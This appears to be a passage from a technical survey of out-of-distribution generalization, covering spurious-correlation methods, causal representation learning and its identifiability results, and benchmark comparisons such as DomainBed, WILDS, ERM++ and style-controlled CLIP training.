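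A minority group may also look different at test time. For example, the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set might all be in forests, while those in the test set are in fields. No mixture of the training groups covers that shift. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) builds versions of Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA with such shifts inside the minority groups, and proposes a larger set $\mathcal{Q}$ to handle them.

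Many researchers have tried to infer the groups instead. The best-known method, Just Train Twice, trains an ERM network briefly, then trains a new network on data in which the examples the first one got wrong appear many times, on the assumption that these are mostly minority examples. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1%, barely above ERM's 73.5%. Another method, GIC, uses a second dataset with different group proportions to learn to predict the spurious attribute. As *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes it, GIC combines the predicted attribute with the label to form groups, which Group DRO can then use.

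*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) brings back the penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx. It first trains a network by ERM and measures how strongly the network's features support each example's correct label. It then splits the data at the median of this measure into two artificial environments, continues training with both penalties, and finally retrains the last layer on balanced validation data. If ERM learns the shortcut first, the examples that contradict the shortcut should end up in the low-support half. On Waterbirds, a perfect split would give one environment with about 10% of the birds on unusual backgrounds and another with none, which is the kind of variation that IRM needs.

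ProME averages 87.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. This three-point gap is only weak evidence that ProME is better, because the earlier scores come from other papers with their own training setups. In a more informative controlled comparison within the paper, Wang and colleagues computed the split either from the network being trained or from a separate, fixed one. Before last-layer retraining, the first version scored 78.9% and the second 69.0%. Retraining on balanced data closed the gap, bringing the scores to 90.3% and 90.6%.

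ProME also uses the labelled validation groups to choose between models. This is normal in the field. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares rely on group information for the final choice, including those designed to work without it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods on small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations and found that this choice becomes unreliable when the validation set contains very few minority examples. A tool that infers groups by clustering explanations of the network's decisions also struggled with severe imbalance.

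Methods that use such explanations directly generally did better there than Group DRO and DFR, although Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to an already biased network instead of training with it from the start. The most consistent method edits each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This requires no group labels and can work even when the training data contain no minority examples. But the teacher has to judge every edited image correctly, which in practice requires a human expert.

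## Causal representation learning and the recovery of causes from raw data

Group DRO needs someone to name the spurious feature, and a teacher who judges edited images has to know which edits change the correct label. Causal representation learning tries to get this kind of knowledge from the data. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) set out the programme in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. The goal is to find the hidden causal variables that generated raw inputs such as pixels or sensor readings, together with the graph of which variable influences which. This is more ambitious than IRM, which looks for features with a stable relationship to one label, because it aims to recover the variables whatever the label is.

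In the usual setup, a structural causal model generates a few hidden variables $Z = (Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$, such as an animal's shape and the lighting. A mixing function $g$ then turns them into the observation, $X = g(Z)$, which has many more dimensions. The learner sees only $X$. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) contrasts this setup with causal discovery, which looks for the graph among already measured variables.

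Schölkopf and colleagues expect most real-world changes to affect only a few causal mechanisms. At sunset, for example, every pixel in a photograph of a scene changes, but the only mechanism that changes is the lighting. A model with a separate module for each mechanism could relearn the lighting module and keep the rest, so it should need fewer examples to adapt. A classifier that relies only on the unchanged modules wouldn't need to adapt at all.

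### Why the data do not reveal the causes

Suppose that pictures of a ball vary in only two ways, its size $Z_1$ and its brightness $Z_2$, and that these are independent standard Gaussian variables. Now rotate them by any angle $\theta$:

$$Z_1' = Z_1\cos\theta + Z_2\sin\theta, \qquad Z_2' = -Z_1\sin\theta + Z_2\cos\theta.$$

Each new variable has variance $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, and their covariance is $-\cos\theta\sin\theta + \sin\theta\cos\theta = 0$. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so the rotated pair has the same distribution as the original. A model that undoes the rotation and then applies $g$ produces the same pictures from $Z'$ as $g$ does from $Z$. So no number of pictures can show whether the hidden variables are size and brightness or two blends of them, such as those produced by a 45-degree rotation.

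The difference matters when the data shift. If the test pictures are one unit brighter, only $Z_2$ changes in the original description, but both variables change by 0.71 in the description rotated by 45 degrees. A classifier that uses $Z_1'$ to judge the ball's size will make mistakes, even though the sizes have not changed.

If the mixing is linear, Gaussian variables are a special case because they can stay independent when rotated. With other distributions, rotation makes the variables dependent, and independent component analysis, a classical technique, uses this to find the right axes. This fails when the mixing is nonlinear, because one can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching, which leaves the variables independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled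 Representations* that for any two or more independent variables with a density, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. So unsupervised disentanglement, which means learning a separate coordinate for each factor from unlabelled data alone, is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images might still suit the methods people use. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six regularization strengths with 50 random seeds on seven image datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

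They also found no reliable way to recognize a good model without labels. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials. Higher scores also did not reliably mean that a classifier needed fewer examples, which is one of the main benefits claimed for the programme. However, this result is weak evidence against that claim, since the methods did not reliably disentangle anything.

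Causal links between the hidden variables make the problem harder still. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example with two independent noise terms, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, of variance 1:

$$Z_2 = \varepsilon_2, \quad Z_1 = -Z_2 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_1 = -2Z_1 + 2Z_2, \quad X_2 = 2Z_1 - Z_2.$$

Substituting the first two equations into the others gives $X_1 = -2\varepsilon_1 + 4\varepsilon_2$ and $X_2 = 2\varepsilon_1 - 3\varepsilon_2$. A model where the hidden variables are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, and neither influences the other, therefore fits the data equally well. Even a second environment may not distinguish the two models. If it reduces the variance of $\varepsilon_2$ to 1/4, both predict the same new covariances.

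### What restores identifiability

A different kind of environment does settle this example. Suppose an intervention removes the effect of $Z_2$ on $Z_1$, leaving $Z_1$ equal to its own noise, with variance 1. The variances of $X_1$ and $X_2$ become 8 and 5, and their covariance becomes $-6$. The model without a causal link cannot produce these numbers through a change to the variance of $\varepsilon_1$ or $\varepsilon_2$ alone, so the data rule it out.

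A perfect intervention removes a variable's dependence on its causes. Squires and colleagues proved that, in linear models with some data collected without interventions, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is sufficient for identifiability and, in the worst case, necessary. If the interventions only alter the dependence, the data still show which variables are upstream of which, but not which causes are direct. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extended the result for perfect interventions to models with more hidden variables than observed ones.

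von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, dropped the assumption of linearity. With two hidden variables, one perfect intervention on each is still enough, barring finely tuned coincidences. For larger numbers, their theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each variable, so five variables would take ten environments. The learner doesn't have to know which variable each intervention targeted. But each environment must change only one variable's mechanism, which is more realistic for a laboratory than for a set of hospitals, since hospitals usually differ in many ways at once.

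Environments can also help without perfect interventions. In the ball example, suppose a second photographer's lighting varies more, so the variance of brightness is 4 instead of 1. The variables rotated by 45 degrees now have a covariance of 1.5, while size and brightness remain independent. Only the original axes, up to swaps and changes of sign, are independent in both sets of pictures.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, turned this idea into a general method for nonlinear mixing. The method needs an auxiliary variable, such as the time or the recent history of the observations. It trains a classifier to tell real pairs of observation and auxiliary value from shuffled ones, and the hidden variables can be recovered from the features the classifier learns. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent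 Component Analysis* (2026) points out that guarantees of this type hold only as the amount of data goes to infinity, so they can't be used to decide how much data to collect.

Another approach uses pairs of observations from before and after a change. If someone photographs a ball, turns up the lamp and photographs it again, only the true variable for brightness differs between the pictures. If a model instead learned two variables that each mixed brightness with the ball's position, both would differ. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that such pairs can identify the causal variables and their graph, even if nobody knows what changed in each pair. These pairs are hard to get outside simulations. A simulator can render the same scene twice with the same noise, but a hospital can't observe the same patient at the same moment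 with and without a drug.

Time series can play a similar role. The CITRIS method learns from sequences labeled with the variable that was intervened on at each step. The table compares what these approaches require and what they can recover.

| Extra information | Main conditions | What the data determine | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect intervention per variable | Linear causal relations, linear mixing | Variables and graph | Order and scale |
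| Two perfect interventions per variable | Known number of variables; noiseless, invertible mixing | Variables and graph | Order and nonlinear rescaling of each variable |
| Auxiliary variable | Hidden variables independent once it is known; its values change their distributions in varied ways | Variables | Order and nonlinear rescaling of each variable |
| Pairs before and after a change | Same noise in both observations, apart from the intervention | Variables and graph | Order and nonlinear rescaling of each variable |
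| Time series with interventions | Known targets; no causal effects within a time step | Variables, possibly with several dimensions each | Invertible transformation of each variable |

The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless for prediction, because a flexible classifier can undo a rescaling, but it is a bigger problem for measuring causal effects. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that one can't estimate the average effect of a treatment on a hidden outcome if the outcome's scale is unknown.

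### A test on a simple optical system

Researchers mostly test these methods on synthetic data that satisfy each method's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical device instead. Their light tunnel has a coloured light source at one end, then two rotating polarizers, a camera and several light sensors. The experimenters set the five hidden variables themselves, so they know the right answer. These variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarizers.

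The optics are simple. The polarizers dim the light roughly in proportion to the squared cosine of the angle between them, and a small neural network can imitate the images well. An ordinary supervised network can also recover all five settings from the images, so the images contain the necessary information.

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods. For each one, they generated the tunnel's settings to match the method's assumptions about the hidden variables, which left the real optics and sensors as the main possible source of mismatch. They also ran each method on data from a noiseless simulator of the tunnel.

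- **Contrastive causal representation learning** uses interventions on single variables. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments. The average correlation between the true and recovered variables was 0.285 on real images and 0.891 on simulated ones, where 1 is perfect. The recovered graph differed from the true one by 7.6 edges on average with real images and by 2 with simulated ones.
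- **Multiview learning** looks for the variables that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the light's colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover the polarizer angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though the angle sensors measure those angles almost directly.
- **CITRIS** failed on both kinds of data. Each group of learned variables should predict its own setting with an $R^2$ near 1 (the share of variance explained), but the average was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data.

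Noise is the most likely explanation for the first failure, since it was the main difference between the real and simulated images. It can't be the main explanation for the other two methods' results, which were about the same on both. Gamella and colleagues checked their code on the original synthetic problems and searched over many hyperparameters, but they could not rule out the network architecture or a shortage of data as reasons for the failures. The test therefore doesn't refute the identifiability theorems, but it does suggest that people should not expect the available methods to find the causes in a real system, even a very simple one.

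The scores have known flaws. Yao and colleagues show that when one hidden variable influences another, a representation can predict a variable it doesn't contain. Suppose $Z_2 = 2Z_1 + e$, where $Z_1$ and $e$ are independent and both have variance 1. A representation of $Z_1$ alone then predicts $Z_2$ with an $R^2$ of 0.8. In one of their simulations, a nearly perfect representation of one variable scored 0.75 and 0.80 on two others it should have excluded. A deliberately contaminated version still scored 0.94 on the intended variable. But these flaws generally make a method look better than it is, so they don't explain the low scores in the light tunnel.

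Some work from 2026 still relies on simulated images to check whether a method finds the right variables. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) is about predicting how cells respond to interventions, but it reports $R^2$ values of 0.96 and above on rendered pictures of 3D objects. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) also uses a synthetic benchmark, because the true values of hidden variables are hard to obtain for real data. These results show that recovery can work when the assumptions hold, but the contrastive method also did fairly well on the tunnel's simulated images.

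### Accuracy on new data

A method could fail to recover the exact causes and still predict well after a shift, so OOD accuracy needs its own tests. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (Alimisis and Diou, 2025) comes closest to a success on real images. The task is to name the action, such as opening or closing, that happened between two pictures. At test time, the actions involve kinds of objects that the model never saw in training.

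Their method computes features for both pictures, subtracts one set from the other, and classifies the difference. Two extra loss terms push the difference to be sparse and to look the same for different objects, reflecting the idea that an action changes only a few causal variables. Unlike most of the methods above, it uses action labels during training.

| Method, on real kitchen scenes | Familiar objects | New objects |
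|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a standard image network | 42% | 17% |
| Best earlier method | 52% | 27% |
| Alimisis and Diou | 59% | 34% |

The new method improved OOD accuracy, but it improved accuracy on familiar objects by the same amount. All three methods lost 25 points when the objects were new. So the new method seems to be a better classifier overall rather than less sensitive to this shift, and Alimisis and Diou say its accuracy is still too low for practical use.

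The results are more encouraging on simulated scenes with a single object, where accuracy on new objects rose from 47% for a baseline to 75%, while accuracy on familiar objects hardly changed. However, a version that classified the difference with an ordinary loss, without the two extra terms, reached 67%, so most of the gain came from ordinary training with a better-designed architecture. One could fairly credit causal thinking for the architecture, but these results are not evidence that recovering a full set of causal variables improves accuracy.

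Yao and colleagues found a different kind of benefit on real data. They used videos from a randomized experiment on whether exposure to a substance changes how much ants groom each other, and compared 2,400 models that classify grooming. Among those with an accuracy above 80%, models whose outputs depended only on the grooming, according to a statistical test, gave less biased estimates of the effect of exposure. This is useful for science, but the study measured bias in a causal estimate, not accuracy under a shift.

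Little empirical evidence therefore supports the programme. The theoretical argument for it starts from what information a system would need to be robust.

### Do robust agents need causal models?

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure decision quality by regret, the difference in expected utility between the best possible decision and the agent's own. They assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. They also assume that its decision doesn't affect the environment, as in ordinary classification, and that the best decision depends on the environment's distribution.

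The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions. For a simple illustration, suppose a doctor has to guess whether a patient has a disease, without seeing any symptoms, and gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess. The disease has some probability $p$, which we don't know. Now consider shifts in which an outside intervention gives the disease to a share $q$ of patients, chosen at random. The probability of disease becomes

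$$q + (1-q)\,p,$$

and the best guess switches from "healthy" to "ill" when this passes one half. If the doctor switches at $q = 0.375$, we can work out that $p = 0.2$.

We can repeat this after an intervention that exposes every patient to a suspected cause. If the doctor now switches at $q = 1/6$, the probability of disease under exposure must be 0.4. So the exposure causes the disease, and we have learned the size of its effect from the doctor's guesses alone. A doctor who always makes the best guess must in some sense know both probabilities.

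The reconstruction is less precise if we allow some regret. With a regret of up to 0.1, the doctor might switch at any probability of disease between 0.45 and 0.55. If the switch happens at $q = 0.375$, we can then infer only that $p$ is between 0.12 and 0.28. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regrets, the error in the causal model grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough for low regret under known shifts.

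The theorem assumes robustness to a very large set of shifts, including interventions on variables that the agent never observes. Few real systems need to be this robust. A hospital model that only has to stay accurate when laboratory equipment changes could do so without representing how all the diseases and treatments affect one another. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much.

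They present the result as a justification for causal representation learning. It supports the goal, because any method that achieves this much robustness has to learn causal relations. But it gives no reason to prefer a dedicated causal training method, since the result holds "regardless of how the agent is trained". If ERM on sufficiently varied data produced a network with low regret under all these shifts, that network would have learned a causal model too. In the theorem's sense, learning a causal model means only that somebody could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The network doesn't need a separate internal variable for each cause, which is what causal representation learning tries to produce.

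The theorem also implies that no training algorithm can guarantee low regret under every shift if the training data and the method's assumptions leave several causal models possible. For example, a single dataset of features and labels generally doesn't show whether the features cause the label or the other way round. Richens and Everitt note that unlabelled data from a shifted environment could in principle settle this. Interventions and varied environments matter, whatever the training objective, because they too can rule out some of the possible causal models.

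Richens and Everitt cite some evidence that ordinary training can learn causal models in practice. Other researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board without any causal objective. When they edited that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions outside the training distribution. Othello has exact rules and no hidden confounders, so this is only weak evidence about messier settings such as hospitals.

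## Image benchmarks that compare the methods with ordinary training

If ordinary training (ERM) on varied data can pick up causal structure by itself, IRM, Group DRO and similar methods are worth using only when they do better than ERM on the same data. Before 2020 this was hard to judge, because researchers tested their methods on different datasets with different networks, and some did not say how they had chosen their hyperparameters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that gives every method the same data, networks and amount of tuning.

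### DomainBed

The first version compares nine algorithms on seven image datasets. Three are ERM, IRM and Group DRO, which here treats each training environment as a group. Four others train the network to produce similarly distributed features in every environment. CORAL, for instance, matches the features' means and covariances. The remaining two are Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different environments, and MLDG, which uses meta-learning.

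The test goes like this:

1. Hide one environment of a dataset and train on the others.
2. For each algorithm, draw 20 random hyperparameter settings and train a network with each.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy in the hidden environment.
4. Do the same with every other environment as the hidden one, and average the results.
5. Repeat the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so that the error bars include luck in the search.

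This took 45,900 networks. The table gives the accuracies when the rule in step 3 uses only data from the training environments.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
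| PACS | Style: photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.7 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Office-Home | Style, from clip art to photos | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 68.6 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 47.2 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 46.4 |
| DomainNet | Style, from photos to quick doodles | 41.2 | 35.7 | 33.7 | 41.8 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 |

CORAL has the highest average of the nine algorithms, 0.2 points above ERM. IRM and Group DRO have lower averages than ERM, mostly because of their results on DomainNet. On the other six datasets, their averages are within half a point of ERM's, so the choice of algorithm hardly matters for most of these shifts.

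The 2021 published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tested fourteen algorithms, up from nine, on the same seven datasets. It still found that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average.

ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On Office-Home, for example, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%, and on PACS 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this came from a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They point out that other methods might improve with the same changes. But the other methods did not outperform ERM under equal conditions, so at least some of the gains reported in earlier papers probably came from comparison with a weak baseline.

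### Choosing a model without test data

Model selection is easy in ordinary machine learning. Researchers try several settings and keep the one that does best on held-out data. In domain generalization, the held-out data come from a different distribution from the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for selecting a model in this setting.

Training-environment validation sets aside 20% of each training environment and picks the network with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out images. This makes sense if the test environment resembles the training ones.

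Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation trains a network on all but one of the training environments, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment. It then retrains on all of them with the settings that did best on average. This assumes that training and test environments are random draws from one population.

Test-environment validation, called the oracle, picks the network that does best on held-out images from the test environment. To limit the use of these images, the benchmark allows only one evaluation on them per hyperparameter setting and no early stopping.

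| Rule | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-environment validation | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM is either no better than ERM or almost 12 points better, depending on whether test data are used to select the model. We can roughly account for ERM's average accuracy of 52%. When the held-out environment is the one where the link between colour and label is reversed, a network that relies on colour is right 10% of the time. When either of the other two is held out, the training data include the reversed environment, so colour is nearly useless in the pooled data and ERM learns the shape of the digit, which gives 75% accuracy. These three accuracies average 53%.

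IRM was meant to handle the case where the reversed environment is hidden. But on held-out images from the other two environments, a network that classifies by colour is right 85% of the time, and one that classifies by shape only 75%. So even if one of the 20 IRM runs had learned to ignore colour, training-environment validation would have rejected it in favour of a run that had not. Validating on a left-out environment doesn't help either, because Colored MNIST has only three. With one hidden for testing and another left out for validation, each network trains on a single environment, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

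The 70.2% comes from test-environment validation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider a valid way to benchmark. They have good reason, since someone with labelled images from the test environment could simply add them to the training set.

Tuning on the test environment also removes the guarantee that made IRM attractive. IRM with a penalty weight of zero is the same as ERM, so searching over the weight is partly searching over how much to rely on colour. If the weight is chosen using test images, the spurious feature has been identified from those images rather than by the invariance principle. The result also gives no guarantee about any further environment. If colour had stayed reliable in the test environment, the same procedure would have picked a network that relies on it.

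When both methods are validated on the test environment, IRM narrowly leads ERM, 69.2 to 68.9. This lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM is ahead by 1.8 points on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. This seems right to me, both logically and as good practice.

 Choosing hyperparameters takes assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data, just as fitting the model does.

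### Natural shifts

Some of DomainBed's shifts are artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets whose shifts arise in real use, and it includes data other than images. The table shows seven of the datasets, each with its own measure of performance (higher is better).

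| Task | Environments | ERM, in-distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 323 cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 5 hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | 51 experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Toxic online comments | 16 demographic groups | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
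| Land use in satellite images | Years and regions | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | 2,586 reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | 8,421 repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Ordinary training (ERM) has the best score on eight of the ten datasets, even though it loses a lot of accuracy out of distribution and so leaves plenty of room for improvement. CORAL has a small lead on the camera traps, and IRM does very badly on two of the image tasks.

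A drop in performance can come from harder test data as well as from the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting heads of wheat, with training fields in Europe and test fields in North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, a model will do worse there even without any shift. To separate the two effects, they trained a second model on a mixture that included the test environments, where they had enough data, and compared both models on the same test images. They also left out datasets where the shift did no harm. In records of police stops in New York, for example, a model did worse for some racial groups and locations, but training on those groups and locations didn't help.

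Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters on a validation set from environments that appear in neither the training nor the test set, such as different cameras. This is fair, since a real user could do the same, and it should suit the specialized methods better than validation on the training environments. They found that it worked at least as well as in-distribution validation, whereas DomainBed's leave-one-out rule did worse than its in-distribution one. The number of environments may explain the difference, since hundreds of cameras probably give a better idea of how a model will do in a new environment than three drawing styles do.

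Group DRO's clear win is on toxic comments, where the test groups all appear in training and only their proportions change. This is the kind of shift that Group DRO covers. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM on this dataset to their implementation, which samples the minority group more often. This fits the earlier finding that simple reweighting does about as well as Group DRO on these comments.

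### A stronger baseline

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) asked in *ERM++* how much better ERM could get if people tuned more than the usual few settings. Their version trains until validation accuracy stops improving, instead of for a fixed and fairly short time, then retrains on the training and validation data together. It starts from better pretrained weights, fits the new last layer before the others, and averages the network's weights during training. It still minimizes the plain average loss.

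The table gives average accuracy on DomainBed's five datasets other than the two versions of MNIST, all with the same type of network.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 64.5 |
| ERM with weight averaging (SWAD) | 66.9 |
| CORAL with SWAD | 67.3 |
| ERM with SWAD and MIRO | 68.1 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 |
| ERM++ with MIRO | 69.4 |

SWAD and MIRO beat plain ERM by a clear margin, but neither looks for relationships that are stable across environments. SWAD only averages weights, and MIRO keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones. CORAL, which compares environments, adds 0.3 points to ERM and 0.4 points to SWAD.

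Weight averaging was also the most important part of ERM++, which fell to 65.9 without it. With the older pretrained weights, ERM++ scored 67.6, slightly below the best earlier combination, so its lead over that combination depends on better pretrained weights.

The choice of pretrained weights matters even more for vision transformers, a newer type of network. Teterwak and colleagues applied ERM++ to four pretrained ones. Two had learned from versions of ImageNet with 1.4 million and 14 million images, and scored 65.3 and 67.5. CLIP, which learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, scored 76.9. DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without any labels, scored 78.6. This 13-point range is much larger than the differences between training algorithms in DomainBed. The amount of data doesn't fully explain it, since DINOv2 beat CLIP with about a third as many images.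 Accuracy on ImageNet doesn't reliably predict accuracy on DomainBed either. Among the older networks, one set of weights was four points better than the standard set on ImageNet but four points worse on DomainBed.

### Had the models already seen the test styles?

A pretraining set of 400 million web images may include many sketches and cartoons, in which case the sketches in PACS are not out-of-distribution for a network trained on it. Teterwak and colleagues looked for copies of benchmark images in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images that they used as a stand-in for such pretraining data. In samples of 200 images per dataset, they found near-exact copies of 9% of the images from PACS, 8% from Office-Home and 7.5% from DomainNet, but none from Terra Incognita or VLCS.

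CLIP without further training follows a similar pattern, scoring 96.1% on PACS but 23.1% on Terra Incognita and 19.7% on satellite images. Fine-tuning a pretrained network with ERM++ helped a great deal on the last two. Starting from DINOv2, it reached 67.4% on Terra Incognita and 54.8% on satellite images.

Copies are only part of the problem, because a model can learn what sketches look like from other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by taking the style out of the training data altogether:

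1. They started from a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, which has about 200 million images.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, going mainly by whether the image keeps fine texture.
3. They trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted as natural, or as renditions, really were.
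4. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the standard test sets in the same way.
5. They trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures and compared their accuracy.

All the training sets in the table have 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images, about 8–14% renditions | 37.0% | 39.6% |
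| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

When renditions were removed from the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found about the same ratio between the two accuracies with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding natural images did not reduce the difference. They conclude that CLIP's apparent robustness to style comes largely from training on those styles.

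An earlier study had removed only near-copies of the test images and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images left in that training set were renditions, which probably explains the difference.

The experiment covers a single kind of shift, and its largest training set is a seventh the size of CLIP's. Natural images also helped somewhat with renditions, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. (The best ratio of renditions to natural images is between 1:3 and 1:1 according to the paper's text, but between 1:1 and 3:1 according to a figure caption.) For someone who just needs a classifier that works on sketches, a modest share of sketches in the training data is enough. The result is less encouraging for shifts that nobody has thought to include.

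### When one classifier suits every environment

A sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog have the same correct label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the right label for a given image. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, argue that this is why pooled ERM is so hard to beat. This is essentially covariate shift, so a flexible enough network loses nothing by training on the pooled data. (Whether benchmarks like these contain the shifts that invariance methods were designed for is a separate dispute.)

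Concept shift is a different matter. Suppose half of all annotators call a certain sentence positive with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. In the pooled data the sentence is positive half the time, so a classifier that sees only the sentence is wrong 50% of the time. One that also knows the type of annotator is wrong 10% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap between the two error rates is at least

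$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest lead in probability that the likeliest label has over the runner-up, and $\epsilon$ is the chance that two randomly drawn descriptions of the environment call for different labels. Here $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, so the theorem promises a gap of 0.2, and the actual gap is 0.4.

One study gave ERM a description of the environment as an extra input. On sentences whose annotators often disagreed, adding the annotator's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%, while IRM scored 48.1% and Group DRO 49.1%. This gain is surprisingly large, and a detailed profile may partly serve to identify the individual annotator. On the product reviews from WILDS, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. On PACS, with features from a large CLIP model, ERM scored 98.6% both with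 and without the description.

Zhu and colleagues' method uses whatever changes between environments, which IRM discards, so it requires some information about the new environment at test time.

### Newer methods on video, sound and text

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input. It compared ERM with eight newer methods by training 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of training and test environments, choosing hyperparameters on the training environments. The table shows two of the eight methods, MOOSA and JAT. MOOSA adds self-supervised tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another, and JAT trains the network to remove information about which environment an example came from.

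| Task | ERM | MOOSA | JAT | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 74.5 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 91.7 |
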